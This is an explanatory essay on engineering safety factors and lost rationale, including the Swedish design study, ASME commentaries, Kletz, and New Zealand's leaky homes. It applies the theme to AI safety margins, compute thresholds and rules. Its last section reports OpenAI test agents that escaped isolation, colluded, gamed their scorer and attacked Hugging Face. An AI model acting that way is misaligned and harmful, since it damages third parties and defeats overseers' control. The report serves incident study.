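Structural engineers can also disagree, even though steel and concrete vary less than soil. In *Uncertainty Caused Variability in Preliminary Structural Design of Buildings*, Fröderberg and Thelandersson (2015) asked practising engineers in Sweden to work separately on a preliminary design for the same building. The engineers calculated noticeably different forces in the same parts of the structure. They had to decide how the floors share load between columns and how the building resists wind, and a code leaves much of that to the designer.

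The Swedish study had no measured answer to compare the designs against, so it shows disagreement rather than error. Some of the differences may have been harmless, because a ductile structure can often redistribute its load. The designs were also preliminary, and an office would normally refine and check them before construction.

Disagreement of this kind can still make failure much more likely. Take the safer of the two rods in the reliability example, with an average strength of 200 kN, an average load of 100 kN, and scatter of 10% in strength and 20% in load. Suppose that different engineers' calculations of the load vary by 10%, and each engineer sizes the rod to suit their own figure. The scatter in strength then rises to √(10² + 10²), or about 14%. The reliability index β drops from 3.5 to 2.9, and the chance of failure rises from about 2 in 10,000 to about 2 in 1,000. The 10% is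 an assumption, but it is small compared with the spread in the geotechnical contests.

One protection is to have a second engineer calculate the forces independently. If the two results are very different, the engineers have reason to look for the cause before anyone builds. But engineers who share the same data and training can agree on a wrong answer, as the seven misses at MIT suggest.

### Why experience teaches little about collapse

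Some professions do develop reliable intuition. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how fire commanders and other experts make good decisions under pressure, spent several years trying to work out when to trust an expert's intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the expert's surroundings must contain regular patterns and that the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

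Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who learn within minutes how a patient responds to a dose, with radiologists, who may never hear whether a diagnosis was right. A structural engineer can be in either position, depending on the question. Engineers who specify floor beams hear fairly soon if the floors sag or bounce, and foundation engineers can measure how far a building settles, so their judgment on these matters should improve with practice.

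Structures follow regular physical laws, so the first condition is often met for collapse as well. The feedback is what's missing. Imagine an engineer who designs 20 structures a year for 40 years, 800 in all, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing during its life. A less careful colleague designs as many, but each has a 1 in 1,000 chance:

| | Careful engineer | Less careful engineer |
|---|---|---|
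| Chance that one structure collapses | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected collapses among 800 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Chance of no collapse at all | 92% | 45% |

The second engineer's work is ten times as dangerous, yet there is nearly an even chance that none of it will ever collapse. Neither the engineers nor a client choosing between them could learn much from a clean record. In practice they would learn even less than the table suggests, because many collapses would come decades after the design, when the engineer had moved on or retired.

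Engineers can even draw the wrong lesson from a record free of failures, as they did with thick concrete slabs without stirrups. An engineer who reduces a safety margin and sees no harm feels vindicated, but everyday loads give almost no information about strength.

Engineers on the space shuttle had more evidence to judge from, because they could recover the solid rocket boosters after a flight and examine the joints. The risk estimates Feynman collected from engineers were far closer to the programme's eventual record than those of managers, who were further from the hardware. This is only one comparison, and the managers also had reasons to be optimistic, but it is what one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

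A profession can learn from events that are too rare for its members to learn from individually. Ten thousand engineers with the careful engineer's record would together see about 800 collapses from 40 years of design. If someone investigates those failures and a committee turns the findings into rules, a beginner can benefit from more failures than any expert will witness. This is a good reason to follow a code over one's own instinct in ordinary cases. In unusual cases, the engineer has to judge whether those past failures are relevant, and a code that gives a number without the reason for it is little help with that, as is a career without a collapse.

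## Attempts to keep reasons attached to rules

Engineers have tried at least four ways of supplying the reasons that codes leave out. Code committees publish explanations beside their rules. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, wanted every plant instruction to carry an account of the accident behind it. Researchers have written software that records design decisions as engineers make them. Some governments have rewritten their codes to state the goal in place of the recipe. The people who do the extra work are not always the ones who benefit:

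| Remedy | Who does the extra work | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary or criteria document | The committee, at each revision | Designers of unusual structures, later committees |
| Accident beside the instruction | The writer of the instruction | Operators and later managers |
| Design-decision record | The designer, at every decision | Engineers who inherit the design |
| Performance-based code | Designers and officials, on each unusual project | Owners who want a new or cheaper design |

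### Commentaries and criteria documents

ASME's older rules for pressure vessels set the wall thickness with a simple formula and relied on the safety factor to cover uncalculated local stresses. Its newer rules required designers to calculate those stresses, and in return let them load the metal more heavily. ASME (1969) explained this exchange in a booklet on the criteria behind the newer rules. The basic stress limit rose from a quarter of the metal's breaking strength to a third, and from five-eighths of its yield strength to two-thirds. For steel that yields at 250 MPa and breaks at 400 MPa, the limit rises from 100 to 133 MPa, so a rod carrying 100 kN needs 750 mm² of cross-section instead of 1,000.

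The committee's reason for the lower factor was that detailed analysis removed the need for a large one "to cover unanalyzed areas". An engineer who reads this knows that the lower factor requires the analysis. The engineers who reduced the pile depths in New Orleans, by contrast, had only the word "uncertainties" to explain their rule.

The booklet's entry on metal fatigue, which is cracking under repeated loads, gives the range over which its rule was tested. The committee started from tests on small polished specimens, then divided the stress by 2 or the number of cycles by 20, whichever was safer. If specimens cracked after 100,000 cycles at some stress, a vessel could undergo at most 5,000 at that stress. The committee warned that a vessel should not be expected to last 20 times its specified life, because the factors had to cover size, environment and scatter in the data. Researchers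 then checked the result on vessels 12 inches and 3 feet in diameter. None cracked right through in less than three times the permitted number of cycles, or 15,000 in this example. A reader who expected a vessel to last 20 times the permitted number could therefore have overestimated its life by a factor of nearly seven.

Even this entry left unclear whether the factor of 20 allowed for hot reactor water. It includes "environment" among the things the factors cover, but elsewhere the booklet makes the designer responsible for environmental conditions such as corrosion. In a 2007 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Chopra and Shack separated the parts of the allowance, reducing the factor on cycles to 12 and adding a separate correction for the water. They could do this because the earlier committee had listed what the 20 was for.

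Other entries only restate the rule. One of the special limits is a modified value of Poisson's ratio, which measures how much a material narrows when stretched, for calculating local thermal stress. ASME gives neither the value nor the reason for changing it. The reason need not have taken much space, since the booklet explains another special limit in two sentences. The booklet is more useful to later engineers where it acknowledges judgment. It states that one exception for thermal stress rests on the committee's opinion that it was safe, and it labels several assumptions in another rule as unconservative.

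Writing a commentary takes little work compared with the research behind a code. ASME's booklet is just over twenty pages long. But a designer may never see an explanation that is published separately. ASME now puts the basis for its stress values in mandatory appendices to the code, although its broader commentary is in a separate companion guide. Commentaries can also be wrong, as the changing explanations of the one-third stress increase showed. The 2007 revision is good evidence that written reasons help the people who revise rules, but there is much less evidence on whether they help ordinary designers make fewer mistakes.

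### Kletz and the accident beside the instruction

Kletz, a safety adviser at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), circulated a newsletter about accidents. *Some Accidents Caused by Simple Mistakes* (Kletz, 1978) referred readers to nine earlier items about similar accidents. His division had been describing the same kinds of mistake to its staff for years, and people were still making them.

Kletz argued that organisations forget the lessons of accidents because the people who learned them leave. In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993), he proposed that companies record the reasons for their instructions and codes beside the text, with accounts of accidents that would not have happened if people had followed them. For example, an instruction might require fitters to bolt a steel plate across a pipe before they open a pump, even if they have already closed the valve. This could look like a waste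 of an hour to fitters who haven't read that a closed valve once leaked hot oil, which caught fire. A manager who wants to drop the plate could also learn from this account what would have to replace it. Kletz advised companies never to abandon a procedure until they knew why someone had adopted it.

According to Human Factors 101's *Remembering Trevor Kletz* (2020), Kletz thought blaming accidents on human error was as unhelpful as blaming falls on gravity. By that standard, "the fitter was careless" would be a poor note. At ICI he had staff discuss accidents and work out their own recommendations, and he reminded them in the newsletter that these were "yours, not mine".

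Each note takes a few lines, though a company may not want a written record of every injury its plant has caused. The notes can't cover an accident that hasn't happened yet, and a vivid story about one hazard may lead readers to overlook another that the same rule prevents.

Few studies have tested the idea directly. CEP Magazine's *Are We Reliving Past Incidents* asserted, about twenty years after Kletz's book, that the industry was still repeating its accidents. It gave no count, and repeated accidents across the whole industry don't show how plants with such notes performed. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from a European safety research association, suggests why notes might achieve little by themselves. A company has to report an accident, analyse it, plan a correction, carry it out and check that it worked. Failure at any step can prevent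 learning, and a note preserves the analysis without making anyone act on it.

### Software that records design decisions

Kletz's method begins with an accident, but most design decisions never cause one. Around 1970 the design theorist Horst Rittel developed the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), a way to record decisions as they are made. The designer writes down a question, the possible answers, and the arguments for and against each. For the steel rod, the question might be whether to use a safety factor of 1.67 or 2. An argument for 2 might be that nobody can inspect the rod once it is in place. If a later owner adds an inspection hatch, an engineer can see from the record that this argument no longer applies.

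In the 1980s programmers turned the method into software that drew the arguments as a map. Yakemovic and Conklin (1990), in *Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System*, described a field trial at the computer maker NCR. Although Conklin had helped create the software, he and his colleagues later called the trial only a "limited success" in *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking* (Conklin, Selvin et al., 2003). They also reported that a 1994 survey of such tools had found weak evidence that they were useful enough to justify the effort of building them. A commercial successor, QuestMap, had a few long-term users before market pressure ended it.

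The main difficulty was getting designers to enter their reasons. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1991) had already reported "fundamental obstacles" to documenting design arguments. Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005), in *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale*, break the work into four tasks that a designer has to do while also designing:

- separate ideas that people expressed together
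- decide whether each is a question, an option or a criterion
- give it a short name
- link it to the rest

They add that no designer will do this just for an unknown person who might need the record at some unknown date. Filming every meeting would take almost no effort, but then someone would have to search the film. Buckingham Shum (1996), in *Negotiating the Construction of Organisational Memory Using Hypermedia Argument Spaces*, notes that when teams form for one project and then break up, their members' reasons are easily lost, but the same turnover makes a shared record harder to build.

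One solution is to have a specialist record the reasoning. With Compendium, the successor to QuestMap, a trained facilitator maps the discussion on a screen during the meeting. This gives the team a shared picture of the problem straight away, but the method requires a skilled person in the room.

The best-known example of wide use is at Rolls-Royce, where engineers use DRed, a simpler program from the University of Cambridge. *A Tool for Capturing Design Rationale* (Bracewell and Wallace, 2003) explains that DRed diagrams can go directly into review meetings and design reports, so they are immediately useful to the designers who make them. Eureka's *Colouring the path to design success* reports that the company introduced DRed to 600 designers in Britain, Germany and Canada with a two-and-a-half-hour course. The training would have taken 1,500 hours in all, less than one engineer's working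 year.

Rolls-Royce also made DRed mandatory for design reviews, so the figure of 600 doesn't show how many designers would have chosen it. Bracewell, Ahmed and Wallace (2004), in *DRed and Design Folders*, found practising designers "surprisingly willing" to use the program, but the three researchers were assessing their own work. Cambridge's submission to the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, credits DRed with a key role in two major aerospace incident investigations between 2008 and 2013. The university had an interest in showing a large effect, and nobody ran the same investigations without the software for comparison.

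A record helps only if later engineers can understand it. *Evaluation of How DRed Design Rationale Is Interpreted* (Aurisicchio, Gourtovaia and colleagues, 2007) studied whether they can. In a version of the work summarised in *Special issue design rationale*, aerospace trainees read either DRed records or ordinary reports and then answered questions. Such an experiment can test whether readers find the reason for a decision, but not whether they then design better engines.

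### New Zealand's performance-based code

Scotland replaced minutes with words in its fire guidance, but a performance-based code goes further by making the required result the law. A designer who reads the clause can see what it is for, which ought to prevent one kind of forgetting. New Zealand adopted this approach for buildings generally. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the new code came into force on 1 January 1993 and was meant to help the economy by encouraging innovation and efficiency.

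For outside walls, the goal was to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. A designer could follow an official "acceptable solution", which counted as compliance, or persuade the local council that another design would meet the goal. The second route, like a safety case for an AI system, requires an argument from evidence.

Within a few years, many new houses were rotting. *Building* counts 89,000 leaky homes built between 1992 and 2002, a quarter of all new homes. The count begins before the code took effect, so the code can't be responsible for all of them. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimated financial liability of NZ$11.3 billion. A higher estimate of $33 billion assumes that 110,000 homes would cost $300,000 each to repair or replace.

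The NZ Herald largely blames the leaks on untreated timber frames and new types of cladding. Other countries had accredited the claddings, but they performed badly in New Zealand's wet weather, so builders were in effect using them outside their tested range. The code's goal was clear, but builders couldn't learn from it which walls had kept water out in that climate.

New Zealand's builders had long used pine framing treated with boron, mainly to protect it from wood-boring insects. A 1995 timber standard allowed untreated framing if it was kiln-dried, because the insects posed little threat to dry wood. But boron also slows rot, which mattered once water got into the walls. If someone had followed Kletz's advice and written the reason beside the old requirement, the note would probably have mentioned only the insects.

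Zuccollo and Hensen report that earlier reviews concluded that the performance-based law itself had failed. According to Laxon's extracts, the official investigation by Don Hunn, a former head of the country's public service, described the Act as a product of the laissez-faire thinking of its time and said that it needed reassessment. Mosley also points to political pressure to make building cheaper.

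Building Today, a trade magazine, defends the code by saying that "not one leaky building complied" with it. That is true almost by definition, because the code required walls that didn't let in damaging water. But an official approving a drawing has to judge whether the wall will leak before it is built, and can't do that from the code's goal alone. The magazine also points out that the original acceptable solution covered only three types of cladding, and those only nominally, and gave no effective guidance on windows. Its writers had assumed that architects would work out the rest. Many designers and builders therefore relied on their own judgment for the details where water gets in.

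The stronger defence of the code is that oversight failed. In 1995 the national regulator, the Building Industry Authority, reviewed and approved North Shore City Council's inspection system. In 2003, after the crisis had emerged, it strongly criticised the same practices. *The BIA and leaky buildings* recounts that the council sued and a divided Supreme Court found that the regulator had little or no legal liability. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* describes weak feedback from local councils and uncertainty about who was supposed to identify and analyse failures. Vancouver also had a crisis of leaky apartment buildings in the same period under a largely prescriptive code, which counts against blaming the form of the code alone.

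The political scientist Peter May connected the two explanations in a 2003 article on the "saga of leaky buildings". A performance-based system gives people discretion over how they build, so it depends on someone checking the results and being answerable for them. In New Zealand, that accountability was weak. On this view, poor inspection can do somewhat less harm under a prescriptive code, because a builder who follows good instructions will usually build a sound wall. May's account fits the evidence better than either side's simpler version. It also implies that governments moving to a performance-based code should expect to spend more on inspection and research, whereas New Zealand had hoped to reduce the burden of regulation.

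Mumford suggests treating a new regulatory system as an experiment and asks whether that would have given early warning of the weaknesses. Checking a small random sample of homes might have been enough. If a quarter of new homes had detectable leaks, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 20 would be 0.75²⁰, or about 1 in 300. Inspectors would have had to open up walls that looked sound, and some leaks would have taken several years to appear, but the inspectors would not have needed to wait for owners to notice the rot.

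New Zealand tightened its system with a new Building Act in 2004. In 2020, EBOSS's *New Zealand Building Act review considerations* argued that cautious officials were limiting the innovation the code was meant to allow. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits Peck's point that following a written rule is easier to defend than departing from it.

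## Numerical safety margins in AI frameworks and laws

AI developers began to publish numerical margins in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to strengthen its safeguards before any model became capable enough to need them. It adopted a sixfold margin to avoid discovering too late that a model had reached that point, and kept the margin for thirteen months. Anthropic publicly logs changes to the policy and usually gives reasons, so the history of its numbers is easier to trace than that of most engineering factors.

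### The sixfold buffer

A model would reach the first capability threshold that Anthropic (2023) expected its models to reach if it could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic would not train such a model until the company had better protection against theft, and would not release it until expert testers had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

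Thorough tests are slow, and a model keeps improving between them. Anthropic therefore scheduled its tests by effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, adopting it doubles the effective compute. Tests were due after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic aimed for each test to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin.

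Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the test is set to trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 passes, and the next test comes at 396. That test triggers, and effective compute can then grow by about half before the model becomes dangerous.

Anthropic explained that it made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could safely continue during the tests. It did not explain why it chose a fourfold interval or why it thought the remaining factor of 1.5 was enough. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for tests after every doubling of effective compute, while Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold increase, which equals Anthropic's entire buffer.

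A factor of six is larger than the 1.5 used for aircraft, but effective compute grows very quickly. Anthropic later estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes six months, and the last factor of 1.5 takes about six weeks.

### Improvements after training

Developers can make a finished model more capable by fine-tuning it, giving it tools such as a web browser, or having it produce several answers and choose the best. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses such gains as the extra training compute needed for the same improvement. Most of the techniques it reviews matched the effect of more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1%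 as much as the original training.

The table is based on the worst case, in which a model barely passes one test and then grows fourfold before the next. The dangerous level is six times the level that triggers the test.

| Gain from new techniques since the last test | Multiple of the trigger level reached | Share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 67% |
| Three months at 3x a year | 5.3 | 88% |
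| Six months at 3x a year | 6.9 | 115% |
| One technique worth 5x | 20 | 333% |
| One technique worth 20x | 80 | 1,333% |

The last two rows apply only to techniques unknown at the time of the test. Anthropic wanted its testers to use close to the best available methods, and it counted anything a model could do after further work at under 1% of its training cost. The results should therefore already reflect any known technique worth 5x. Davidson and colleagues also based their estimates on published benchmarks, and the gains from several techniques may not multiply when a developer combines them.

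The rate at which new techniques appear is a fairer test of the buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, puts that rate at threefold a year and calls the figure an "informal estimate". If it is right, the buffer was just large enough for tests every three months but too small for tests every six. A steady annual rate doesn't account for sudden jumps, though, and a single technique that gives a fivefold gain could use up the remaining margin as soon as someone discovers it.

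The first policy anticipated part of this problem. It suggested that higher levels of risk might require a larger buffer because of the pace of post-training improvements. Its definition of effective compute also accounted for better fine-tuning, but it proposed tracking effective compute with measures such as a model's error in predicting text, which wouldn't reflect gains from a new tool or a better prompt.

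### Why Anthropic dropped the buffer

In October 2024 Anthropic withdrew the sixfold buffer and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the three-month deadlines had led teams to run tests often when they could have been improving them, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough "to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" a model needed.

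Anthropic also published a review of its first year under the policy, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. In one domain, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because they had no method that could predict it confidently. They relied on observation and rough forecasts, and judged the risk to be minimal.

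An engineer can check a rod's safety factor by pulling a sample until it breaks. Anthropic could have checked the buffer directly only by training a model well past the trigger and seeing whether it became dangerous, which the buffer was meant to prevent. It could have extrapolated from smaller models instead, but engineers who extrapolated from 13-inch concrete beams to very thick slabs were badly wrong. On this evidence, Anthropic was right to stop claiming a margin it couldn't measure.

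Making the two changes together is harder to defend. NASA asks for a larger factor when engineers test less, whereas Anthropic doubled the calendar interval between tests and removed the stated margin in the same revision. But the revision also began requiring staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round. The changelog gives a reason for each change but doesn't discuss their combined effect.

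Other numbers from 2023 had similar histories:

| Number in the 2023 policy | Recorded reason | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every 4x in effective compute | To limit how far a model could overshoot | Anthropic kept it in 2024 and left it out of the 2026 versions |
| Tests every 3 months | To catch improvements after training | Six months from 2024; since 2026, a general risk report every 3 to 6 months |
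| Further work costing up to 1% of training | None for the figure itself | In 2024 Anthropic asked testers to match the likely efforts of attackers |
| 50% success on tasks related to self-replication | "An attempt to establish some threshold", as Anthropic wrote in 2024 | Anthropic made it a checkpoint that prompts more testing |

The explanation of the 50% figure is unusually frank. Without it, a later reader could easily assume that experiments had shown that the danger begins at 50%.

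### Arguments in place of fixed levels

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stopped specifying safety levels for future models. For each dangerous capability, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, and describes what that argument would probably need. Anthropic said it couldn't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. It acknowledged that developers might disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. New Zealand's building officials had the same difficulty when they had to judge from a goal alone whether a wall would leak.

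The 2026 policy also weakened the commitment because of competition, a concern unrelated to measurement. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its own industry-wide recommendations regardless of what competitors do, because it thinks pausing alone could leave less careful companies in the lead.

The new approach often uses words where the old one used numbers. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive tendency to pursue unintended goals that nobody has noticed. Two of its four supporting claims are that such a tendency is "unlikely", and the other two are that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four modest claims can support a strong conclusion if they are independent, but they support much less if they share a blind spot. The seven engineers at MIT may have shared one when they all wrongly predicted the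 height at which an embankment would fail.

One important number survived, the threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. In 2025 Anthropic set it at twice the normal pace of progress and showed its working. Training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms had contributed another 2.8, and post-training improvements an informal 3:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two years of such progress in a single year would be a factor of 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Squaring magnifies any error in the informal estimate. The threshold would be about 550 if the post-training gain were 2, and about 3,500 if it were 5.

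Anthropic has since revised the wording repeatedly. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double progress. Version 3.1 ruled out that reading. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress made without significant help from AI. It also requires that automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The policy clearly identifies the hazard as AI progress that speeds up further AI progress, but gives no reason for setting the threshold at a factor of two rather than 1.5 or 3.

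Anthropic's own progress soon tested the definition. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks investigating the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes values well below and well above two, so the estimate can't establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

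On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Including expected doublings partly replaces the old buffer, since the company can act before the evidence is complete.

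Whether Anthropic acted early enough is disputable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic admitted that it had not always noticed such accelerations promptly and was considering another revision of the policy. By the end of the month, it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

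### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly used a simpler measure, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

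The Act's preamble calls training compute one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities, given the state of the art when the law took effect. It also says the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, but it doesn't explain why the threshold was set at 10²⁵. The European Commission wrote in a December 2023 Q&A that the threshold covered the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Gemini. The threshold reflected current practice, as the 1.5 factor for aircraft did.

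The American number is ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order gave no reason for the number, which was to apply only until the Commerce Department defined a replacement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same number that year in SB 53, its law on frontier AI, and New York did so in the RAISE Act. California's law does require a state department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definition. Still, a provisional number has become part of two state laws, much as the 1.4 factor for one spaceplane's booster became a precedent for crewed spacecraft.

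Better algorithms change what these thresholds mean. At the 2.8-fold annual gain in Anthropic's calculation, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in August 2024 would take only 1.3 × 10²⁴ two years later. DeepSeek's V3 model shows the effect. The Chinese company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers used for each piece of text, and 14.8 trillion pieces of training text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per piece, the main training run took

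6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

or a third of the European threshold. The model outperformed the original GPT-4 on many benchmarks, and outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵. The compute needed for that level of performance had fallen roughly sixfold in 21 months, which is what a 2.8-fold annual gain predicts. This is only one comparison, and benchmarks don't measure danger directly.

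Meanwhile the largest developers keep using more compute. At 4.2-fold growth a year, a company goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about nineteen months. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers large models that are no longer remarkable and excludes small ones that match the models it was written for.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for compute thresholds to work. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend a narrower use in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They consider compute a good first filter for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny, because regulators can estimate it before training begins and it is relatively easy to verify. They don't think it should determine which safeguards a model needs.

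METR's findings at Anthropic support both positions. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so a regulator watching only compute would have missed it. But a developer of Anthropic's size would be well above the thresholds anyway, so the filter would have flagged it for scrutiny. The danger is that legislators will keep attaching duties to a convenient number, as England did with the 18 m height threshold for buildings.

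Compute is a particularly poor filter for modified models. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a company that modifies someone else's model should take on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a company could improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, while using only 1% of the original compute, which is less than a thirtieth of the Commission's threshold.

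### The European code's margin without a number

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but Meta declined to sign. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to define risk levels in terms of what a model can do, and to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

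The code sets no value for the margin. It requires one that is appropriate to the risk and that allows for specific uncertainties:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the tests may have understated its abilities, or similar assessments may have been wrong before
- people or the model itself may get around the safeguards

Engineers seldom get such a clear list. Because ASME recorded what its fatigue factor of 20 was meant to cover, later researchers could replace part of the factor without guessing, and a regulator could use the European list in the same way. But a signatory that must turn the list into a margin has no common unit for the items on it. It might express six months of post-training gains as a factor of 1.7 in compute, while the chance that someone defeats a safeguard is a probability, and the two can't simply be multiplied.

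The signatories' frameworks show some of the options. Anthropic's July 2026 policy contains no numerical margin between a test result and a dangerous capability, and it leaves regulatory requirements that go beyond the policy to separate documents. Google sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published shortly before the code, Google reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google thought a revision of the model in the next few months might reach the critical level. This expresses the margin in time, which is easier to act on than a multiple of compute, but the margin shrinks if progress speeds up.

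### What a later reader could recover

A future engineer or official who inherits these documents would find different parts of the rationale in each:

| Document | Hazard covered | Tested range | How the number was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes | Little beyond the models of the day | Partly: six had to exceed four |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Yes | Partly: growth rates from 2018 to 2024 | Yes for the 35x rate, including its informal part |
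| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | Partly: a baseline of at least three model generations | The doubling has a definition and an example, but no reason for the value |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly: the state of the art in 2024 | Only in the Commission's separate explanation |
| US executive order, 2023 | Broadly | No | No, but marked as provisional |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in detail | No | It has no number |

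The changelog in Anthropic's July 2026 policy still gives the company's reason for dropping the sixfold buffer, so anyone who proposes a new one can start from that objection. A Californian official who wonders whether the 10²⁶ compute threshold is still right has less information. If the official knew which models the threshold was meant to cover and how capable they were, they could work out how much compute now produces the same abilities.

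## Rules of practice for AI developers and the incidents behind them

AI developers have begun to turn failures into rules, and quickly, though so far most of the new rules bind only the company that wrote them. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its findings, together with changes to its own rules, on 26 August, 44 days after the attack. By comparison, Britain introduced a new building regulation two years after the collapse at Ronan Point, and the American Concrete Institute introduced a new shear rule eight years after the Wilkins warehouse failure.

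### Who investigated, and on what terms

OpenAI ran the main investigation, and outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked its understanding of events. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

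OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four habits of the agents: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Training had reinforced some of this behaviour. OpenAI had also run the tests without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products. When it later added its standard instructions and software controls to the same kind of test, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

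Impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The two investigations explain the agents' motive slightly differently. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer who accepted only OpenAI's explanation might concentrate on hiding the answers, which would do little to stop agents that want to fool the scorer.

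One OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

Three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. Investigators of a collapsed building never get records like these. But OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except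 where the report notes otherwise.

METR also acknowledges knowing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and says this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The independent team that investigated the New Orleans floodwalls had less reason to worry about this, because it did not need the Army Corps of Engineers to invite it back. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, posted on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked for investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes, and suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents.

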